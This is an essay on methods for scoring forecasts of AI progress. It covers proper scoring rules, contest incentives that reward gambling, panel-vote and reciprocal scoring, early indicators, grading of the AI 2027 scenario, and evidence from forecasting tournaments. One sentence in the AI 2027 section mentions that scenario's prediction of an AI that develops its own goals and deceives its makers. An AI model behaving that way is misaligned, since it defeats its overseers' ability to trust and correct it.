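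Weather forecasters have long used skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, because the divisor depends on what happens. Suppose the reference forecast for explosive progress is 10%, A also believes 10%, and the organizers divide A's Brier score by the reference's. The reference scores 0.01 if explosive progress doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so the same squared error counts 81 times as much in the first case. A then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.14%. Over many independent questions the reference's average score stabilizes and the distortion fades, but it would remain at full strength for anyone scoring a single set of AI scenarios.

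Metaculus's Peer score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the same question:

Peer = 100 × (ln p_k − ln G),

where G is the geometric mean of everybody else's probabilities for the outcome. If A and B were the only participants and progress was fast, A would get +51 and B −51. The scores of all participants always add up to zero. A can't change what other people reported, so subtracting their average leaves A's incentives alone.

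Scoring forecasters against their rivals can reward them for exaggerating their disagreement with the group. In the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists have used in forecasting experiments, a forecaster who gives an event probability p earns p divided by the group's average p, minus 1, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the same calculation uses 1 − p. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If a large group averages 15% for explosive progress and A believes 10%, A expects to gain most by reporting 0%.

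Timing can distort incentives too. Explosive progress might become obvious in 2028, but nobody can rule it out until the end of 2031. If a platform averaged each forecaster's scores only up to the day a question resolved, forecasters would benefit from exaggerating the chance of explosive progress at first and lowering it later, because only explosive progress could end the question early. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero for each remaining day.

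### How little one outcome proves

Even if A's column is exactly right, there is a 35% chance that progress is steady and B gets the better score. The chance of A scoring better when B's column is exactly right is 30%. Anyone who used the scores to choose between A and B in January 2032 would therefore have a good chance of choosing the wrong one.

The gap between two forecasters' log scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. Raising e to the power of the gap gives the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Fast progress, for example, favours A by five to three. Even a stall, the strongest evidence in the table, favours A by only five to one, so no outcome could settle the argument.

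If A is right, the average gap per question in A's favour is

0.10 ln 5 + 0.20 ln 2.5 + 0.35 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln(5/3) + 0.10 ln 2 = 0.30.

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total gap of ln 20, or 3.0. Reaching it takes about ten independent questions on which A and B differ as much as they do here, or about eleven if B is right, because the average gap is then 0.27.

These figures are averages, and the gap varies a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.79, more than twice its mean. If A is right, B still has slightly over a 10% chance of being ahead after ten questions, and it takes about nineteen questions to bring this down to 5%.

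Independent questions are scarce. A forecaster could easily answer ten questions about 2031, on topics such as benchmark scores, chip sales and software employment, but the answers would depend largely on the same pace of progress. If that pace surprised everyone, most of the ten would come out in the same direction and provide little more evidence than one. Asking the five-band question again every five years would give questions that overlap less, but the tenth would resolve half a century from now.

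Comparing forecasts takes even longer when events are rare. Serafini and colleagues compare two forecasts for a map of 10,000 cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. They calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference in score and prefer one forecast only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. With either the Brier or the log score, they would prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 did. If the higher forecast is right, about 10 cells will have earthquakes on average, and more than 12 will only about one time in five. So even with 10,000 cells and one forecast three times the other, the comparison would usually be inconclusive. An organization that publishes scores for AI forecasters could report such ranges alongside the rankings.

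### Why a single prize rewards gambling

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who want a high average score do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Most forecasting contests reward whoever finishes first, which changes the best strategy.

Suppose A and B compete on the five-scenario question, the better log score wins, and A has a good idea of what B will report. If A reports honestly, A wins unless progress is steady, and so expects to win 65% of the time. But A could report 0% for a stall, 8.5% for slow, 70.5% for steady, 15.5% for fast and 5.5% for explosive. Each figure except the first is half a percentage point above B's, so A would win unless progress stalled, and would expect to win 90% of the time. The organizers would then receive two nearly identical forecasts and learn nothing about A's actual view, including that A considers a stall five times as likely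 as B does.

With hundreds of contestants, copying is useless, and the best strategy is to gamble. If A reports honestly, somebody else will have given a higher probability to whichever scenario occurs, so A has almost no chance of finishing first. If A instead puts 95% on explosive progress, A has a 10% chance of winning, because A wins if it happens unless someone else has put even more on it. The winner will then probably be somebody who bet heavily on the scenario that occurred.

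Contestants do this in practice. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games, held on the data-science competition platform Kaggle. The winner modelled both the games and competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

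Paleka and colleagues apply the argument to benchmarks that rank language models as forecasters. A model with information up to September 2024 might be asked about American politics and economics in 2025, where many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A good forecaster averages over both results, but a model that assumes one winner throughout will look better if it guessed right. In their worked example, a hidden fair coin decides whether the other coins in a series land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and an honest one says 50%. Over a long series, the honest forecaster almost always comes second, whichever way the hidden coin fell.

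A benchmark of AI questions would have the same structure, with the pace of progress as the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing models gamble deliberately, since models' answers are often inconsistent with one another. Even without deliberate gambling, if somebody tests fifty models with different biases on one period, the top one is likely to be a model whose bias matched that period, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event, such as an election, decides the results for all of them.

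A less accurate forecaster can win a tournament by luck even when everyone is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most common winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers, so their scores were nearly identical, while some of the many weaker ones had errors that happened to be in the right direction. When Aldous made everybody less accurate, the better contestants won more often. In one-to-one comparisons, a forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller beat the other about three times in four. The model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, though Aldous accepts that people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong together.

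### Contests that keep forecasters honest

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that honesty may not be the best strategy however many questions a competition has, though many organizers assume that enough questions make it so. In the paper's example, one contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, and all the others say 50%. On the Brier score, an honest 90% beats the others if more than 70% of the events go as expected, but a report of 70% beats them if more than 60% do. By reporting 70%, the better-informed contestant accepts a lower expected score for a better chance of finishing ahead. Contestants who are behind have an incentive to gamble instead.

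Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure about the other's answers. This is more likely with a moderate number of questions, because over a very long contest the better forecaster pulls clearly ahead.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. With two contestants and a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each one's chance is 50% plus half the difference between their scores. A's chance is 62% if progress is fast and 39% if it is steady. A's expected chance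 is 54% with an honest report and lower with any other, including the near-copy of B that won 90% of the time under the old rules.

When a lottery decides the prize, the better forecaster often loses. Witkowski and colleagues reduce this problem by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But separate lotteries guarantee honest forecasts only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's view of the others, which is rarely true of questions about AI progress. A single lottery over all the questions keeps forecasters honest even when the questions are related.

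Since 2024, Metaculus has added up each participant's Peer scores over a tournament and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. Squaring rewards some risk-taking, since an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 is worth twice as much as a certain 50. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, a condition that is hard to meet with AI questions.

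Raja and colleagues drop the single winner. In their design, a client who wants a better forecast posts a question and a reward, and forecasters submit probabilities with money staked on them. The client gets a pooled forecast in which larger stakes count for more. After the outcome, each forecaster's payment depends on their accuracy and how much they improved on the client's own forecast. A's 10% for a stall would be worth something to the client even if B finished ahead. Organizers still like a single large prize because it attracts attention and is cheap to administer, and Monroe and colleagues report that organizers rarely use the alternatives.

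## Scoring scenarios that resolve late, vaguely or never

A scoring rule can't be applied until somebody decides what happened. For A and B's question that will take until the end of 2031, and many AI questions are harder to settle. We can't measure whether AI has become a "technology of the century", or observe what would have followed from a law that Congress didn't pass. When outcomes are late, unclear or impossible to observe, researchers have tried letting a panel vote on what happened, scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another, and looking for earlier events that favour one scenario over the rest. When nobody has listed the possible answers in advance, they have let forecasters supply their own and checked later whether any of them was right.

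### A vote by the panel

A panel vote in December 2030 will settle LEAP's question about whether AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid. But *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's November 2025 announcement of the results, reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress, which presents an expected vote share as a probability.

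Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and someone who is 99% sure of it, would both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote in 2020 did not mean he had a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the issue with the institute, and by 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The text now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

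titotal's example shows how far apart the readings can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and if it isn't, a 20% chance, because panels make mistakes. The expert also expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 to choose it otherwise.

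| Question | The expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if squared error decides the score? | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 = 37% |
| What share will choose it, if absolute error decides the score? | 13 / 57 = 23% |

titotal rounds the third answer to 35%, though the stated votes give 37%. It is the relevant one, because the institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible results. The fourth answer matches the expert's belief only by coincidence. Absolute error rewards the median, so the expert would still answer 23% after cutting the probability of rapid progress to 1%.

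The calculation also runs backwards. If a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, b the share that would choose it otherwise, and v the predicted share overall, the probability of rapid progress is

p = (v − b) / (a − b).

With v at 23% and a at 86%, p is 27% if b is zero, 17% if b is 10%, and zero if b is 23%, so the published average is compatible with a wide range of beliefs. When Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about AI's economic effects, they asked directly for the probability of each scenario, and the average for the rapid scenario was 14%. An expert with that belief would predict a share of 23% if they expected 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if the scenario happened and 13% if it didn't. The difference in wording could therefore explain the whole gap between the surveys, but it may not, because they asked different people.

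Correcting the text did not fix the data, because nobody can now tell which answers are vote shares. One superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if the question asked for his own probability. Other respondents probably made the same mistake, since the report's main text, its footnote and the questionnaire each used a different reading.

The institute's researchers defended the design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a result against which to score and reward forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the format separates a person's own view from the panel's, so a panellist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of how everyone else will vote. Karger also said that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so this error had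 little effect on them. The argument about disagreement is sound, and titotal accepted it as a reason to include some questions of this kind. The argument that the format separates the two views is weaker. An expert who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or might think that panellists vote more or less at random, and a single number can't distinguish these beliefs.

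titotal proposed asking three questions instead. Experts would give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and likewise for the other scenarios. The vote can score the second answer. titotal thought it could score the third as well, but somebody would first have to decide whether progress really had been rapid, which is what the vote was supposed to settle. The third answer is still valuable as a check. The expert in the table, who believes 23% and expects shares of 86% and 23%, has to predict 37% overall, and an answer of 23% would reveal a misreading.

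In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a clearer question. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although medians don't multiply exactly. The institute's summary describes 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but on these figures the overall probability reaches 50% some years later.

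The summary also defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote requires it to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panellists who remember different versions could vote differently on the same system.

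### Predicting the other team

A panel's vote still takes years to arrive. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a result within days by scoring them on how well they predict other forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes how organizers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams. Each team answers the question and predicts the other team's median answer. The organizers score each prediction against that median with a rule such as the Brier score.

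If the teams can't communicate and neither knows what the other already believes, each can best predict what a careful team will conclude by working out the right answer from the evidence. But the game has other stable solutions. If everybody expects everybody else to write 50%, writing 50% earns a perfect score with no effort. Karger and his co-authors therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, and say that the logic fails without them. Preventing such shortcuts is difficult in AI forecasting because LEAP publishes its panel's medians and Metaculus shows its community's forecasts, so a team could score well by looking up a recent number.

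The main experimental evidence comes from a 2021 paper by Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. They tested the method on questions that did resolve, to compare it with ordinary scoring. Karger and colleagues later wrote that people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events directly, and that the two kinds of forecast were highly correlated when made at the same time. This is encouraging for short-range questions, but it is unknown whether it holds for a question about 2045. The 2022 paper only projects that predictions of other people's forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons than direct forecasts will.

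Reciprocal scoring can also cover questions that will never resolve, such as what a policy would achieve. Teams estimate the probability of a disaster if a government adopted the policy immediately, and again if it did not, and the difference is their estimate of the policy's effect. Specifying immediate adoption avoids the problem with A's forecasts about the licensing law, where the law's passage was mainly a sign of how fast AI was already moving. But nobody can check the estimated effect against real outcomes, and Karger and his co-authors concede that agreement between the teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

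For example, the spring 2026 LEAP survey asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. If these had been two teams under reciprocal scoring, they would have missed each other's answer by six minutes and earned almost perfect scores. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that both groups expected by December had already happened by 8 May, which suggests that both forecasts were too low for the same reason.

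The method also discourages forecasters from using information that they think others lack. Suppose someone in 2025 was 95% sure that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and expected the other team to say 60%, as the median LEAP expert did. Under reciprocal scoring, this person's best prediction was 60%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since shown that 95% was the better forecast, but reciprocal scoring in 2025 would have favored 60%. Karger and his co-authors would pair every reciprocal question with an ordinary one wherever possible, but this helps only with questions that eventually resolve.

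### Updating on dated events

Another way to avoid waiting is to break a scenario into signs that will appear sooner. The question cluster for A's table used METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace as one such sign, and a "yes" raised the probability of explosive progress from 10% to 38%. Most indicators shift the probability much less.

A typical example from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks is the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2028, the median expert expects $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median under rapid progress is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. If the distribution is lognormal, the two 2031 figures imply a log standard deviation of about 0.42.

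Suppose A uses that spread for 2028, takes the experts' $35 billion for slow progress and $50 billion for fast, and fills in the other scenarios by judgment. The FBI then reports losses of $60 billion, the figure A considers typical of explosive progress. The fourth column gives the likelihood of that figure in each scenario, relative to explosive progress. A multiplies each likelihood by that scenario's starting probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

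| Scenario | A before | A's median for 2028 losses | Relative likelihood of $60 billion | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | $30 billion | 0.26 | 3.7% |
| Slow | 20% | $35 billion | 0.44 | 12.8% |
| Steady | 35% | $42 billion | 0.70 | 35.6% |
| Fast | 25% | $50 billion | 0.91 | 33.2% |
| Explosive | 10% | $60 billion | 1.00 | 14.6% |

The probability of explosive progress rises by less than five points, and steady progress is still the most likely scenario. Cybercrime depends on many things besides AI, so the ranges for the scenarios overlap heavily, and even a striking figure is weak evidence of which one is unfolding.

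Indicators can also be used to score forecasters early. A's scenario probabilities, combined with A's estimates of how likely the METR "yes" is in each scenario, give it a 21% chance overall. With the same estimates, B's scenario probabilities give 16.5%. A "yes" would therefore favour A by 1.27 to 1, and a "no" would favour B by 1.06 to 1. Explosive progress itself would favour A by more, 2 to 1, but the METR result arrives four years sooner. The cybercrime figure is nearly useless for this. Losses of $60 billion would favour B by 1.04 to 1, even though B thinks explosive progress less likely, because A also gave more probability to a stall and to slow progress.

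These comparisons work only if A and B agree on how likely each indicator is in each scenario. If they don't, a good score might come from better scenario probabilities or from a better understanding of the indicator, and nobody can tell which.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a way to choose among indicators before any of them resolves. A panel forecasts the distant outcome twice, first supposing that the indicator happens and then supposing that it doesn't. The evidence ratio is the gap between the two average forecasts, divided by the average of the two standard deviations among forecasters. If a panel's average forecast of explosive progress were 38% supposing a METR indicator happened and 2.5% supposing it didn't, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points, the ratio would be 35.5/6.5, or about 5.5. In their example, a baseball result has a ratio near zero because it doesn't change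 anyone's forecast of economic growth.

A useful indicator needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a high ratio. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that a forecaster would learn almost nothing from watching for it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would shift the estimate only a little. Karger and his co-authors recommend looking for questions between these extremes. The ratio also shares a weakness with reciprocal scoring, because it is higher for indicators whose meaning the panel agrees on, whether or not the panel is right.

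### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, so people could start checking it within months. In early 2026, its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They judged that quantitative measures, such as benchmark scores, were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August 2026, they put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

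A pace grade divides the time the scenario allowed for a development by the time it actually took. If the scenario reaches a benchmark score after eight months and it actually takes ten, the pace is 80%. The scenario's two endings split at a decision set thirty months after publication. At a constant pace of 70–90%, that decision would come between the start and the end of 2028.

Whether a pace below 100% counts against the authors depends on what they expected, and their medians at publication were later than the scenario's dates. Taking the middle of each year, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implies an average pace of about 80%, and Lifland's of 2031 implies about 40%. The first grade of 65% was slower than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected. The August grade was about what Kokotajlo expected and around double Lifland's figure. Progress may be uneven, however, since the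 scenario speeds up sharply once AI automates coding.

Even if every prediction *AI 2027* made for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would be weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. Under Bayes' rule, a correct prediction favours a scenario only to the extent that the outcome was less likely under its rivals. Many rival scenarios also included unreliable agents in 2025 and better coding tools in 2026, so those events barely favour *AI 2027*. The predictions that set it apart, such as the theft of a leading model and an AI that develops its own goals and deceives its makers, don't fall due until 2027.

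### Forecasters who supply their own answers

The methods so far need a list of scenarios written in advance, but many important developments were on nobody's list. An open-ended question such as "What will be the main obstacle to AI progress in 2030?" tests whether a forecaster can think of the answer at all, though someone then has to score free-text answers.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a language model on about 52,000 questions of this kind, which other models wrote from news articles. One example asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster gives a single guess and a probability q that it is right, and a second language model judges whether the guess means the same as the true answer (Yulia Svyrydenko, in this case). The score is

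1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Higher scores are better. Chandak and colleagues derive the formula from the Brier score by assuming that the forecaster gives zero probability to every answer except the guess, then adding a constant so that a forecaster with no confidence scores zero.

If the guess has probability p of being right, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting an honest probability. The best expected score is then p², so the forecaster should also name whichever answer seems most likely. But p² is tiny for hard questions, so a good guess gains little. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of questions. When they added one point for every correct guess, the share fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend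 on q, so the forecaster still does best by reporting an honest probability. The work has since appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Curating the Future*.

According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, its zero-probability assumption is technically incorrect, since forecasters usually have other answers in mind. Ignoring the probabilities of those answers is a serious loss when scoring scenarios. Both A and B would guess "steady", A with 35% and B with 70%. If progress turned out explosive, A would score −0.12 and B −0.49. A would do better for being less sure of steady progress, but would get no credit for having given explosive progress 10% rather than 0%. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, has the same limitation even on multiple-choice questions, because it records only the chosen option and the confidence in it.

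Scoring the whole distribution is harder because every forecaster writes a different list of answers. The lists can leave out the true answer, contain the same answer in two wordings, or add up to less than 100%. The log score fails because a true answer missing from a forecaster's list has a probability of zero, which scores minus infinity.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable version of the Brier score. Forecasters name up to five answers with probabilities that sum to at most 100%. The score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the named answers, with the true answer added at 0% if the forecaster missed it. A forecaster who names nothing gets 0, one who is certain and right gets 1, and one who is certain of a single wrong answer gets −1. One worked example is a forecast of the 2026 Super Bowl winner, which was the Seattle Seahawks. Giving Seattle 55%,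 the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% scores 0.725. Giving the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20%, Seattle 15% and the 49ers 10% scores −0.075, slightly worse than no forecast, even though it includes the winner.

Goel and colleagues prove that forecasters do best by reporting their true probability for each answer they name. Adding an answer with probability p raises the expected score by p², which gives forecasters only a small incentive to name unlikely scenarios. If A names all five scenarios, A's expected score is 0.245, of which explosive progress contributes 0.01. An extra scenario that A thinks 1% likely would add 0.0001. A forecaster who is short of time, or has reached the limit of five answers, would sensibly leave it out.

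The proof also assumes that at most one of the named answers can match the truth. This holds for names of football teams, but often not for descriptions of the future. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to "AI progress slows" and 20% to "a chip shortage slows AI progress", and a chip shortage does slow it. If the judge marks both as correct, the formula gives 1 − 0.7² − 0.8², or −0.13. Naming only the first would have scored 0.51, so adding a more specific answer that was also right lowered the forecaster's score.

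Goel and colleagues tested AI agents on 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026, letting them read each day's news and revise their forecasts. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave the right answer the highest probability on 25% of questions. In 27% of the cases where its top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. Asking it each question separately, one day before the outcome, raised its accuracy from 25% to 31% but did not improve its score, because it spread its probabilities badly. Newer models have come out since, but the result shows why accuracy alone is a poor substitute for scoring the whole distribution.

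### Long written forecasts

None of this covers forecasts that run to many pages, such as *AI 2027*. Chandak and colleagues left long forecasts out because it is unclear how to grade them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey published in August 2026, also excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". There is still no agreed method for grading long forecasts, though researchers in narrower fields have tried two partial ones.

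One way to score a forecast without waiting for the outcome is to grade its text against a list of points it should cover. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a study of whether announced company mergers will go through, a language model researches each deal and lists the less obvious risks that a reader could have found within about a week of the announcement. It then marks whether each forecasting report covers each point fully, partly or not at all. This measures how thorough the report was when it was written, but a report could cover every risk and still reach the wrong conclusion.

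Another way to score a written scenario is to break it into claims and check them one at a time. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) does this for written weather reports, and also grades them on six criteria drawn from reports by human forecasters. Weather reports suit the method because they follow a common pattern and can soon be checked against the actual weather. With an AI scenario, somebody would have to decide how much each claim counts. Otherwise fifty safe claims about new chatbots would outweigh one correct claim about a stolen model. A scenario also predicts that its claims will come true together, and checking them separately doesn't test that.

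Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a third option, which is to score an explanation by how much it improves other people's forecasts. Readers give probabilities before and after reading it, and its score is the average reduction in their squared error. Suppose readers of *AI 2027* raise their probability that China will steal a leading American model by the end of 2027 from 20% to 35%. The story scores 0.64 − 0.4225, or about 0.22, if the theft happens, and 0.04 − 0.1225, or about −0.08, if it doesn't. This would penalize a story that makes an event seem more likely only by describing it vividly. The score still can't be calculated until the questions resolve, and it gives a story no credit for preparing readers for an event that no question covered.

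## What forecasting tournaments show about unlikely outcomes

In the laboratory, people tend to give an unlikely outcome too much probability when it is listed among the options and too little when it isn't. Forecasting tournaments test this on real events by collecting thousands of probabilities and later comparing them with what happened. Forecasters gave low probabilities to several advances in AI that then occurred, but they also expected changes that never came.

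### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence services, sponsored yearly forecasting tournaments among university teams. Philip Tetlock ran one team, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. Each year its volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to forecast, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

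The project used the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 when it counts both answers to a yes-or-no question. Researchers scored each forecaster for every day a question was open, carrying the latest forecast forward, and averaged the results. Because people could pick easy questions, the researchers compared each score with the average for the same question. They paid volunteers for taking part regardless of accuracy, which removed the temptation to gamble for a cash prize, although a public leaderboard still rewarded finishing near the top.

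In the first year the project randomly assigned some volunteers to one of two short courses. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving rival outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the experiment.

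| Year | Training | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | both, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | expanded course | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | expanded course | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarize the gain as 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. That is a good result for less than an hour of training, but the absolute gain is small. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 54% would score 0.42, and one who always gave it 56.4% would score 0.38.

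The evidence on whether probability or scenario training worked better is inconsistent. Chang and colleagues found no difference between them among 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found probability training more effective among about 1,600 people from the same year, including those who worked in teams. Both analyses found scenario training better than no training. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research had inflated their probabilities when they imagined many futures, so the warning about totals above 100% may have been an important part of the scenario course.

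In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick a box to show which principle they had used. The 580 explanations marked as using comparison with similar events had a better average score (0.17) than the 400 marked "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" (0.40). But citing wildcards was not reliably linked to higher or lower accuracy. People may have ticked that box mostly on hard questions, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking about rare events is useless.

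### Outcomes that forecasters ruled out

Most of the project's probabilities were close to how often the events happened. The worst errors came from people who claimed to be certain. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, and those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 100% for one answer is 0% for the other, so outcomes that people had ruled out early on happened about three times in ten. Someone who said 70% in those early cases would have had an average Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for saying 100%.

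This is good evidence that forecasters neglect unlikely alternatives, at least when they feel sure early. Mellers and colleagues blame a failure to revise the forecasts. Training reduced overconfidence, and the best forecasters were better calibrated still. At the end of the first year, the project put 60 of its most accurate volunteers, called superforecasters, into elite teams. On questions open for at least a month, their scores improved from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last, while those of untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 to 0.26. Superforecasters also revised far more often, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Their advantage probably wasn't luck, since *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, found that skill was "surprisingly consistent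 over time".

The published calibration curves cover only yes-or-no questions. Some of the project's questions had three to five possible answers, but the curves don't show whether people gave the least likely answer too much or too little probability. That would be the most useful thing to know for forecaster A's five-scenario table.

One question shows how hard it is to judge a low probability from a single event. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the past rate of such clashes, and lowered their estimate as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a poor 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained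 people working alone. But if such clashes occur in one period out of five, 20% was the right starting forecast, even though it scores 1.28 whenever a clash happens.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered subjects much closer to AI scenarios. Between June and October, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

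| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low figure in this table is not always a mistake. Anyone who divides 100% among many possible scores will have given little to the one that occurs. Even with only five scenarios, A's own probabilities imply that the one that comes true will have received 24.5% on average. The experts' average is therefore unremarkable by itself. The stronger evidence of error is that progress was faster than both groups expected on every question.

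Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on all four AI questions and both climate questions, which made them less accurate than experts on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

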